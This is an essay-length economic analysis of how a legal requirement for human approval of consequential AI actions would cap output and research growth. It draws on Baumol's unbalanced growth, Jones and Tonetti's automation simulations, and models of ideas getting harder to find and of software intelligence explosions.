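The distinction matters for Bayesian Investor's main objection to Jones and Tonetti. He expects robots to do general work as well as people by around 2030. After that, he argues, weak links such as energy would no longer involve human labour, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would stop mattering. His argument applies to an economy that is free to automate, whereas a tool AI economy has to keep humans in every decision loop.

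Taken literally, the rule also makes σ zero for each decision. A firm that wants to carry out 1,000 consequential actions needs 1,000 authorisations, and extra analysis does not reduce that number. The economy as a whole is more flexible, because firms can change what they ask people to approve and customers can change what they buy.

Firms could combine many small decisions into a few large ones. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where firms can group neighbouring steps into chains that AI carries out by itself. The amount of human work in a product then depends on how firms arrange the steps. If a drug company could submit a whole chain of experiments for one approval, it could do much more research with the same reviewers. Project approval would encourage firms to group decisions this way, but they couldn't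 do so under a rule that requires approval for every consequential action.

Better tools might also make reviewers faster. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers do not make people better at the tasks they still do by hand. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions this because people often do tasks jointly with AI. Coey also argues that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at whatever task was holding them back. In a tool AI economy that task would be approval, and the tools are meant to help people decide. If the tools doubled the number of sound decisions a reviewer made in a day, they would double the ceiling on output.

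Coey's objection is therefore compatible with approval being essential. It challenges the third premise, that the supply of approval has to grow slowly. The ceiling would keep rising as long as tools kept making people faster at reviewing, but it would stop if reviewers eventually needed some minimum time to understand what they were signing.

Customers could respond by buying more of the things that need little approval. If computer games needed no approval and new medicines needed a lot, games would become very cheap, and people might spend more time playing them. Total output could grow without limit only if games could replace medicines, housing, food and transport well enough. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about unlimited on-screen entertainment, which does not create more land.

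History suggests that people do not substitute between broad types of goods that readily. Aghion and colleagues note that farming and manufacturing became far more productive, yet their share of the economy fell. People bought more of both kinds of goods as prices fell, but not enough to keep their share of total spending from falling. If the rule covered most of the goods people value highly, σ for the whole economy would probably stay below one.

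Premise 2 is therefore plausible if the rule is strict and covers most of the economy, but less plausible if the rule has wide exemptions or lets one signature approve a year of machine work.

### The distance from today's output to the ceiling

The gains of 72 and 400 times are measured from an economy in which people do every task. Today's economy has already made part of those gains. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business by 2023. For this estimate, they had ChatGPT list each sector's essential tasks and judge when machines took over each one, and they call the measurement heroic. Workers did the remaining 19 percent of tasks and received 58 percent of income.

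Suppose that all human tasks are alike and that approval makes up 5 percent of all tasks. About a quarter of the workforce would then already be doing approval, and approval would account for about 15 percent of total costs. Moving everyone else into approval would multiply the amount of it by only 3.8. Output could rise to at most about 8.5 times its present level at σ = 0.3, and about 25 times at σ = 0.5.

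If approval instead accounted for 5 percent of costs, fewer than a tenth of workers would be doing it now. The economy could increase its supply of approval nearly twelvefold, and the ceiling would be about 42 times present output at σ = 0.3 and 230 times at σ = 0.5. So "5 percent" can describe very different economies, and approval's actual share would depend on which decisions the rule covers.

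Even the lower of these ceilings leaves room for decades of growth at the historical rate. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which has made it roughly 20 times as high. At that rate, with a constant population, an economy would take about 108 years to become 8.5 times as rich. If nobody could change jobs, the ceiling would be the 3.6 times in the table, and reaching it would take about 65 years.

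An economy reaches its ceiling only when machines do unlimited amounts of everything else. Suppose everyone in the invented economy has moved to approval and machines do 100 times as much of each other task as people once did. Output is then about 62 times its starting level at σ = 0.3 and 83 times at σ = 0.5. These results are much closer together than the corresponding ceilings of 72 and 400.

At σ = 0.3 the economy is already near its limit, so even much better machines would add little. At σ = 0.5 approval is still fairly plentiful, so better machines would add more. To get within 10% of its ceiling, the economy would need machines that did about 3,400 times as much of every task other than approval. As it grew, it could easily run short of energy or materials before it ran short of people to approve its decisions.

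## Temporary booms, the Baumol effect and long-run growth

The ceilings calculated so far assume that reviewers never get better at reviewing. If they improve slowly, the ceiling rises slowly, and the whole economy's growth eventually falls to the same slow rate. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. The fall can take a very long time, so the economy may grow exceptionally fast for a century first.

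### Fast production and slow approval

The invented economy again has one approval task, 19 production tasks and σ at 0.3. This example assumes that output per worker rises by 10 percent a year in production but only 0.5 percent in approval, and that workers move to wherever they are needed most. Wages are the only cost and everyone earns the same, so approval's share of costs equals its share of the workforce.

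| Year | Approval's share of costs | Output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 16% | 5.7 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 40% | 24 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 70% | 59 | 3.2% |
| 80 | 89% | 91 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 113 | 0.8% |
| 150 | 99.9% | 152 | 0.5% |

The growth rate is roughly an average of 10 and 0.5 percent, weighted by spending on each activity. At first nearly all spending goes to production, so the economy grows almost as fast as production improves. Because σ is below one, spending and workers shift to approval as production gets cheaper, so approval's slower growth gets more and more weight in the average.

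If σ were exactly one, approval would stay at 5 percent of costs and growth at about 9.5 percent. If σ were above one, approval's share would shrink and growth would rise towards 10 percent.

The economy grows at only 0.5 percent a year in the long run, but it is 113 times richer by the end of the first century. An economy that grew at a steady 2 percent would be only seven times richer by then, and would not overtake it until about year 290. A low long-run growth rate is therefore a poor guide to how well off people would be over any period they are likely to plan for.

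### Baumol's original argument

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) tried to explain why American cities kept running out of money. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. He argued that the difference depends on whether labour is only a means of making the product or is part of the product itself. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. But a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that.

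Wages in the two kinds of activity have to rise together in the long run, or the musicians would leave for the factories. The cost of a concert therefore rises without limit relative to that of an air conditioner, however well the orchestra is managed. Baumol thought the same was true of teaching and many city services.

He then asked what would happen if people kept consuming the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, which amounts to setting σ at zero. If the slow activity does not improve at all, the economy grows at the rate

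r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

where r is the rate of improvement in the fast activity, t is the number of years, and K is the number of workers in the slow activity at the start divided by the number in the fast one. With five reviewers, 95 producers and an r of 10 percent, growth falls from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent after 30 years and 1.1 percent after 50. This is much quicker than in the table, where people can substitute a little.

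Approval is more like playing the horn than making an air conditioner, because the law requires the human work itself. Baumol did allow for exceptions, such as recordings, which gave music lovers a close substitute for live performance, and jet aircraft, which let a New York professor lecture in California without losing days to travel. He regarded such gains as real but sporadic, so they raise the level of output without giving the slow activity a high rate of improvement.

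### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The Baumol effect could also run in reverse. If computers are a good enough substitute for everything else, spending shifts towards the fastest-improving part of the economy and growth speeds up. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) simulates an economy in which the technology embodied in computers improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour is 1.25. People reinvest part of the output in more computers, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

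Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and looked for seven signs of its approach in American data. Five were missing:

- Productivity growth was not accelerating.
- Wage growth had slowed since 2000.
- The prices of capital goods were falling more slowly, relative to wages, than before.
- The stock of capital was not rising relative to output.
- Consumers were not shifting their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper fastest.

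On the last of these, he found a slight shift the other way, which is the Baumol effect. In the industries with the best data, it reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol.

The other two signs were present. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of the capital stock made up of software, research and other information capital. Nordhaus extended the first trend and projected a singularity around 2100, give or take 20 years. When he extended the second, the projected date was more than a century away.

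Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats the exercise with 12 indicators. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output and productivity growth were close to their usual range. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital counted as strong evidence, but both had been rising since well before the current AI systems. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move either way. It might rise if firms installed a lot of machinery before output grew much, and fall if each machine later produced far more.

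These results are good evidence that the Baumol effect still limits how much computers contribute to growth. They are much weaker evidence about the next few decades, because the growth rate in Nordhaus's simulation also looks ordinary for a long time before it accelerates.

### What automation contributed after 1950

If slow tasks hold growth back, economies can keep growing by automating more of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of America's past growth came from such automation. In their accounting, productivity growth has two parts. The first is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus general improvements such as better products. The second is capital's share of costs multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people.

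For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the estimate of the first part is at most −0.1 percent a year. The gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year, so nearly all the growth came from machines.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. The machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of costs fell almost to zero, and further improvement would have added little to growth. They calculate that this would have removed at least 87 percent of later productivity growth, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year.

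The figure is sensitive to both σ and the pace of automation. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the freeze in that case. The calculation holds the pace of invention fixed, though they accept that inventors would probably have changed what they worked on.

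A freeze in 1950 would also have been far stricter than most approval requirements, because it would have reserved about two thirds of all tasks for people. A rule that covered only approval would let firms keep automating everything else. The 87 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a tool AI economy would lose, but it illustrates how heavily growth has depended on continuing to automate new tasks.

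### Two simulations of the future

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti also simulate the economy from 2020. Research and production use the same mix of human and machine tasks. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set σ at 0.3 and assume people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year.

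They test three assumptions about the last tasks, each at two speeds: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

The slow speed matches the history of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. The paths with and without a permanent human task are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation but falls towards 0.5 percent a year with a permanent human task.

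In the fast case, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches about 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks permanently require people.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between. So far in the 2020s, American growth has stayed near its historical average rather than the 4.2 percent at which the fast path starts.

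An approval requirement could start to hold back output much earlier than the long wait in the slow simulation implies, perhaps within this century. The tasks that stay human in this model are the ones machines do worst, so firms would have automated them last anyway. A law might reserve approval for people even when AI could already do it well.

The long-run results of these simulations are also very sensitive to the settings. In slides from January, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, and growth exploded even in the middle case, where the human share shrinks but never reaches zero. In the March version, growth in the same case settles very slowly at 19 percent a year. The January forecast for 2060 was only a little higher than the March one, though, with income 19 percent above trend instead of 13 percent.

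### A boom with a cap on automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, posted in May 2023 by a writer using the name aog, describes a much faster boom. It modifies Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI can do a larger share of tasks as training runs get larger. Davidson assumed that a large enough run would automate everything. Aog thought that laws and customers' preferences for human work might prevent this, so aog permanently capped the share of tasks that AI could take over.

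| Most tasks AI can ever do | Growth reaches 10% a year | Growth falls below 10% again | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | Never | 85% a year |
| 99% | 2037 | About 2100 | 81% |
| 95% | 2037 | About 2084 | 71% |
| 90% | 2038 | About 2072 | 60% |
| 80% | 2038 | About 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | About 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | About 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | Not applicable | 6% |

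With a 95 percent cap, growth is explosive at its peak and stays in double digits for nearly half a century. With a 40 percent cap, the boom is short and peaks at 12 percent. Growth in every capped version eventually falls to the rate at which the slowest task improves, as in Jones and Tonetti.

The two models therefore give the same long-run result but different paths to it, mainly because their assumed speeds of automation differ. In the slow simulation, firms at first automate about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve them in about 40 years. In the fast one, the figure is about 4 percent, which would halve them in 17 years. In one uncapped run of aog's model, full automation arrives only five years after growth first reaches double digits.

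This difference matters more than the choice between Davidson's model and Jones and Tonetti's. The fast simulation reaches about 10 percent growth by 2040, a few years after aog's boom begins.

The models also differ in what happens when a machine takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm switches as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and the gain comes later as the machine improves. In Davidson's model, AI can do a task once a training run is large enough. If running the AI is already far cheaper than paying a person, costs drop at once.

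Human tasks must also limit output less in aog's version than in Jones and Tonetti's. Growth of at least 10 percent a year from 2037 to 2084, with a peak of 71 percent, would raise output at least 130-fold. The invented economy's ceiling at σ = 0.3 was 72 times its starting output, and if people improved at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year for half a century, it would rise only to about 90 times. So in aog's version, other tasks must substitute more easily for human ones, or people must get better at their tasks more quickly.

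I would not put much weight on the exact peaks and dates. The uncapped model peaks at 85 percent in one of aog's tables and 109 percent in another. It also assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is capable, and aog suggests adding a delay. In another set of runs, some tasks are much harder to automate than others. Even when half of all tasks are in this group and finishing them takes a billion times more computing power, double-digit growth begins in 2038, 41 years before automation is complete.

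Two findings seem robust: a boom can happen without full automation, and its size depends heavily on how many tasks stay human. Requiring human approval only for large projects might resemble the 95 percent cap. If people had to approve every action, and approvals took up most of what the economy does, the result could be closer to the 40 percent cap.

### If reviewers keep getting faster

After the boom, the long-run growth rate depends on the third premise, that approval capacity grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti assume that humans improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose to fit their low historical estimates. They defend those estimates by arguing that a graduate today without a computer would probably write essays or invert matrices little better than a graduate in 1950. But this comparison leaves out the tools that reviewers would use.

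The historical estimates also vary a lot between industries. In computer manufacturing from 1987 to 2017, human improvement and general productivity gains together could have contributed as much as 9 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti can't separate the two, so the workers themselves may not have improved quickly. Still, the 0.5 percent figure can't be relied on for every kind of work.

If tools made reviewers in the invented economy 3 percent faster every year instead of 0.5 percent, the long-run growth rate would be 3 percent. The difference would be hard to notice at first. After 20 years, output would be 6.1 times its starting level instead of 5.7 times. After a century, output would be about 1,080 times its starting level instead of 113 times.

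To have this effect, the improvement must continue. After a single doubling of reviewers' speed, growth would return to 0.5 percent. A trial that finds AI-assisted reviewers working faster measures only one step of that improvement.

If reviews got faster by 3 percent a year, one that takes half an hour today would take about a minute and a half in a century. Whether it could still be a proper review depends on how the reviewer spends the time. Suppose that 25 of the 30 minutes are spent finding and checking facts, which tools speed up by 10 percent a year, and five are spent weighing them, which speeds up by 0.5 percent a year. The review takes about eight minutes after 20 years and four minutes after 50. By then it is getting faster by less than 1 percent a year, because nearly all the remaining time is spent weighing the facts, which tools barely speed up.

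This is the Baumol effect within a single task. Tools could avoid it by also weighing the options, but at some point the person would no longer be making the decision. A growing population would supply more reviewers and raise total output, though it would not by itself raise long-run growth in output per person.

The third premise is therefore plausible in the long run if sound approval includes some judgement that people cannot hand over or keep speeding up. It is a much weaker guide to the coming decades. Even with reviewers who improve by only 0.5 percent a year, the hypothetical economy grows by more than 3 percent a year for its first 60 years.

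## Research led by a fixed number of humans

In the example above, machines become 10 percent more productive every year. Those gains have to come from research, which people also direct in a tool AI economy. An approval requirement could therefore also slow growth by delaying better machines. The length of the delay depends on how much good tools can help a research staff that does not grow.

### Why steady growth needs more and more research

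The standard model of research comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it advances in a year, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers repeat some of each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

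Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δR^λ/A^β. If R stays the same while A rises, growth slows down. It holds steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

In a semi-endogenous growth model with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, technology grows a third as fast as the research workforce. If the workforce stays the same size, it still makes discoveries, but technology's growth rate falls towards zero.

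Bloom, Jones and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produced by the research effort behind it, which they estimated from spending and the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy had fallen by 5.3 percent a year since 1930. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

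Dividing that fall by the growth of technology, about 1.5 percent a year, gives a β of roughly 3.4. Other wage adjustments in their online appendix (2019) give 2.5 or 2.6. Individual fields vary far more, from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 in one estimate for corn. Chip research became less productive so quickly because companies put a lot of effort into it, which they did because each advance was still worth having.

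Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, while the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

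*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, concludes from this that millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom, because something other than research is holding firms back. But if research still pays off as well as it used to, the true β may be lower than 3, and better research tools would raise growth by more than the formula implies. Patents are also a rough measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for smaller advances. A β of 3 is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence does not establish its exact value.

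### A single improvement and a continuing one

Suppose technology grows by 1.5 percent a year today and the number of researchers stops growing. The table shows how fast technology would then grow without new tools, with tools that double each researcher's productivity once, and with tools that raise it by 10 percent every year.

| Year | No new tools | One doubling | 10 percent better every year |
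|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

A single doubling of research productivity lets the same staff do 20 years of research in ten. Technology growth doubles at once, but the researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. After ten years, technology is 9 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling, and after 50 years it is 19 percent higher. Eventually it is 26 percent higher, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. The long-run growth rate does not change.

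Tools that make researchers 10 percent more productive every year have the same effect as a research workforce that grows 10 percent a year. They add 10/3, or about 3.3, percentage points to growth, though the full effect takes a few decades to appear. After a century, technology is about 21 times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times without new tools. If the tools stopped improving in year 50, growth would halve within about ten years.

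Even a very good AI would have the same kind of effect as the single doubling if it stopped improving. If it made every researcher ten times as productive, technology would end up 2.15 times as high and growth would then return to its old path. For now AI keeps improving, so the last column describes it better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that even partly automating research could raise its output by far more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it.

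This improvement is hard to sustain for a century, though. Suppose that 5 percent of a researcher's time goes to judgement that no tool can speed up or replace. By Amdahl's law, tools can then make her at most 20 times as productive, and productivity gains of 10 percent a year would reach that limit in about 31 years. The level of technology would end up 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Tools that improve every year therefore produce only transitional growth unless people also get steadily faster at the judgement left to them.

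Researchers' measured productivity has fallen since 1930, even though they got better tools, including computers, in almost every decade. This also gives some reason for caution about AI tools, which have to improve research by more than those earlier tools did to raise growth above its historical rate.

AI tools might also lower λ by drawing researchers to the same questions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. It also cites a case where AI spread effort more widely. After the program AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds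 crowding within AI research. Each breakthrough, up to and including large language models, made room for more ideas, but researchers then exhausted them more quickly.

### Bottleneck steps in research

The 20-fold limit assumes that nothing can make up for missing judgement. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows some substitution between the steps of research. He uses an elasticity of 0.5, which he and a co-author estimated for the typical scientific or technological field. The estimate was based on differences between the people in a team, so it may not apply to machines.

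He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would advance if its machines became infinitely productive. Machines, materials and buildings take about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive while people kept doing everything they do now, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of them, because it can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

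Taking over human tasks makes much more difference, as the table shows. Jones's laboratory can use the money it saves on machines to hire people, so its staff grows by half. An economy with a fixed number of researchers can't hire more, so its gain is a third smaller. The last column converts that smaller gain into a final level of technology, using a β of 3.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research, fixed budget | Speed of research, fixed staff | Final level of technology, fixed staff |
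|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| 25% | 4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 225 | 150 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 900 | 600 | 8.4 |

A tenfold acceleration of research requires AI to take over about half of researchers' work, however clever it is. But even a 150-fold acceleration raises the level of technology only about fivefold in the end, because researchers use up the easy ideas 150 times as fast.

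Benjamin Jones expects the effect to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could greatly speed up progress. In drug development, AlphaFold made one important step far faster but did little to speed up the whole process. Such bottlenecks reduce growth twice, first by slowing research within a field and then through the Baumol effect, as slow fields hold back the rest of the economy. He adds that even small accelerations matter, because raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make living standards about 50 times as high in 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

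### Two conditions for a software explosion

A fixed human staff might matter least in AI research, because the AI it produces can help do the research. Tadepalli asks when this would cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. The model uses the 1995 formula, with A as the level of AI technology and R as the combined research of people and AI.

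Better AI adds to R in two ways. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power does on automated tasks. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both of these to hold:

λη/β > 1 (efficiency)

λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1 (capability)

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. If efficiency rises too slowly, there are too few AI systems doing research to keep up as new ideas get harder to find. Even with plenty of these systems, research is held up by the tasks left to people if that share shrinks too slowly.

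On the left-hand sides, the efficiency figure is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. The capability figure is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Progress speeds up only if both figures are above one.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency figure at 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability figure at 3.45. The capability estimate relies on the length of tasks that AI succeeds at 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

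The uncertainty is large. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, but Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, so on recent trends human tasks are not the most likely obstacle.

An approval requirement would reverse that. In Tadepalli's model the human share of tasks never reaches zero, but it keeps shrinking. Suppose instead that the law reserves a fixed share h for people. Even with unlimited AI labour, L human researchers can then support research of at most L/h^(1/(1−σ)), the ceiling from the earlier section. Putting this limit into the growth formula gives

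growth of AI technology ≤ δ(L/h^(1/(1−σ)))^λ / A^β

The numerator can no longer grow, while A^β in the denominator keeps rising. Further research no longer raises the limit, so the capability figure falls to zero, and no gain in efficiency can offset this. A permanent human share of any size would therefore prevent the explosion in all 200,000 simulations.

Having a fixed number of humans lead research would not rule out a very large burst of progress. With 5 percent of research tasks reserved for humans (h) and Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research could reach about 2,170 times what the human staff could do alone. If people still did half of all research tasks, AI could take over all but the reserved 5 percent in less than a year at the recent pace. Progress would begin to slow only as research approached the limit. If the total amount of research then took a month to double, the next doubling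 would take two months and the one after that four.

If the human staff grew or became faster at the reserved tasks, the limit would rise too. The growth rate of AI technology would then settle at λ/β times the rate of that growth or speedup. If reviewers get 0.5 percent faster each year and β is 3, AI technology would grow by less than 0.2 percent a year.

Forethought's odds that AI progress will accelerate are consistent with this result, because Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human bottlenecks. It notes that acceleration is less likely overall once these are included.

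### How much direction research still needs

The law could permanently fix the human share of research, but AI might need far less human help than the law requires. The evidence from 2026 differs sharply between fields.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment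 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be right. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI may have supplied the increase. A steady pace is therefore weak evidence that AI contributed little, and better evidence that the feedback was not yet strong enough to cause acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion using a model in which AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on a broad index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimated gain per point since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent, and rising.

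Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI than doing the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

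With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be five points too high or too low, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. The gap between AI and people is more convincing, especially because newer models did not close it. But the test measures agreement with experts, who may be poor at predicting which research will succeed.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 AI-written economics papers with human-written ones and attributes 71 percent of the difference in quality to the ideas and 29 percent to the execution. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two of the researchers interviewed said that AI produces ideas easily and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad.

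Mathematics is the main exception. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that in October a Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic. In November, three computer scientists published a long-sought algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited AI with the main ideas and said they had verified, simplified and clarified them, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge did more to steer the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

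These results show that AI can do original research with very little direction. But mathematicians had already posed the problems, so nobody had to decide what was worth asking, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Safety proposals and economic theories can't be checked that way. In such research, requiring people to choose the direction would do little harm at present, because they still choose better than AI, but it would do more harm if AI became better at choosing.

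AI could also legally do much of the work in mathematics in a tool AI economy. A system that searches for a proof for three days takes no consequential action, so nobody has to approve its steps. The same is true of simulating a chip or designing a molecule. People would have to approve the research when it used costly equipment, involved patients or led to a product.

The law could then reserve far less than 5 percent of research for people. At 0.1 percent, and with σ still at 0.61, the limit on AI research would be about 50 million times what the human staff could do alone. Research would probably run short of computing power or experiments long before it reached that limit. If people had to approve each step of the work instead, their time could run out first.

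## What human approval costs and which decisions need it

How soon reviewers run out of time depends on how long each decision takes to review and how much output each decision supports. Suppose that 100 million people, about 3 percent of the world's workforce, review decisions full time. If each person works 200 days a year and makes 50 decisions a day, spending just under ten minutes on each decision, together they authorise a trillion decisions a year.

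World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so if all output needed approval, the average decision would have to account for $120 of it. The table shows what would have to change for output to grow tenfold.

| | Reviewers | Decisions per reviewer per day | Time per decision | Output per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's output | 100 million | 50 | 9.6 minutes | $120 |
| Tenfold, from more valuable decisions | 100 million | 50 | 9.6 minutes | $1,200 |
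| Tenfold, from more reviewers | 1 billion | 50 | 9.6 minutes | $120 |
| Tenfold, from faster review | 100 million | 500 | 58 seconds | $120 |
| Tenfold, from some of each | 215 million | 108 | 4.5 minutes | $258 |

A billion reviewers would be more than a quarter of today's workforce, and few people could properly review a contract or a prescription in 58 seconds. The last row is much less demanding. If the increases are spread over 50 years, the number of reviewers, their speed and the value of each decision each have to rise by only about 1.5 percent a year, and output grows by 4.7 percent a year.

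The average of $120 covers a wide range. One signature can authorise a factory worth billions. But an AI agent that took one consequential action a minute, day and night, would take more than half a million a year, so two million such agents would use up the whole trillion.

Approval costs money even when reviewers are plentiful. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 9.6 minutes on each decision, each approval costs $9.60. An AI action that would earn a firm $3 is not worth proposing, and the economy loses that $3 even if reviewers are idle. Requiring human approval for every decision works like a fixed fee, which matters most for small decisions.

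### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on growth as AI gets cheaper. They rank tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and compare two costs for each. The cost to automate task i is

i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. As K grows, this cost falls towards zero for every task. A firm gives a task to AI once the cost drops below the wage of the person who does it.

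The cost to verify the result is

w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience and t is the time until anyone can tell whether the result was good. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while an investment in a start-up may take years to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time as a cost because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is clear. A firm verifies the task only if the cost is below its budget for checking.

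Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, experience is 10 and the budget is $200 per task. The firm can then afford to verify any task whose outcome becomes clear within 20 hours. If experience falls to 5, the limit drops to 10 hours. More computing power does not change either limit.

The two comparisons divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
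| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

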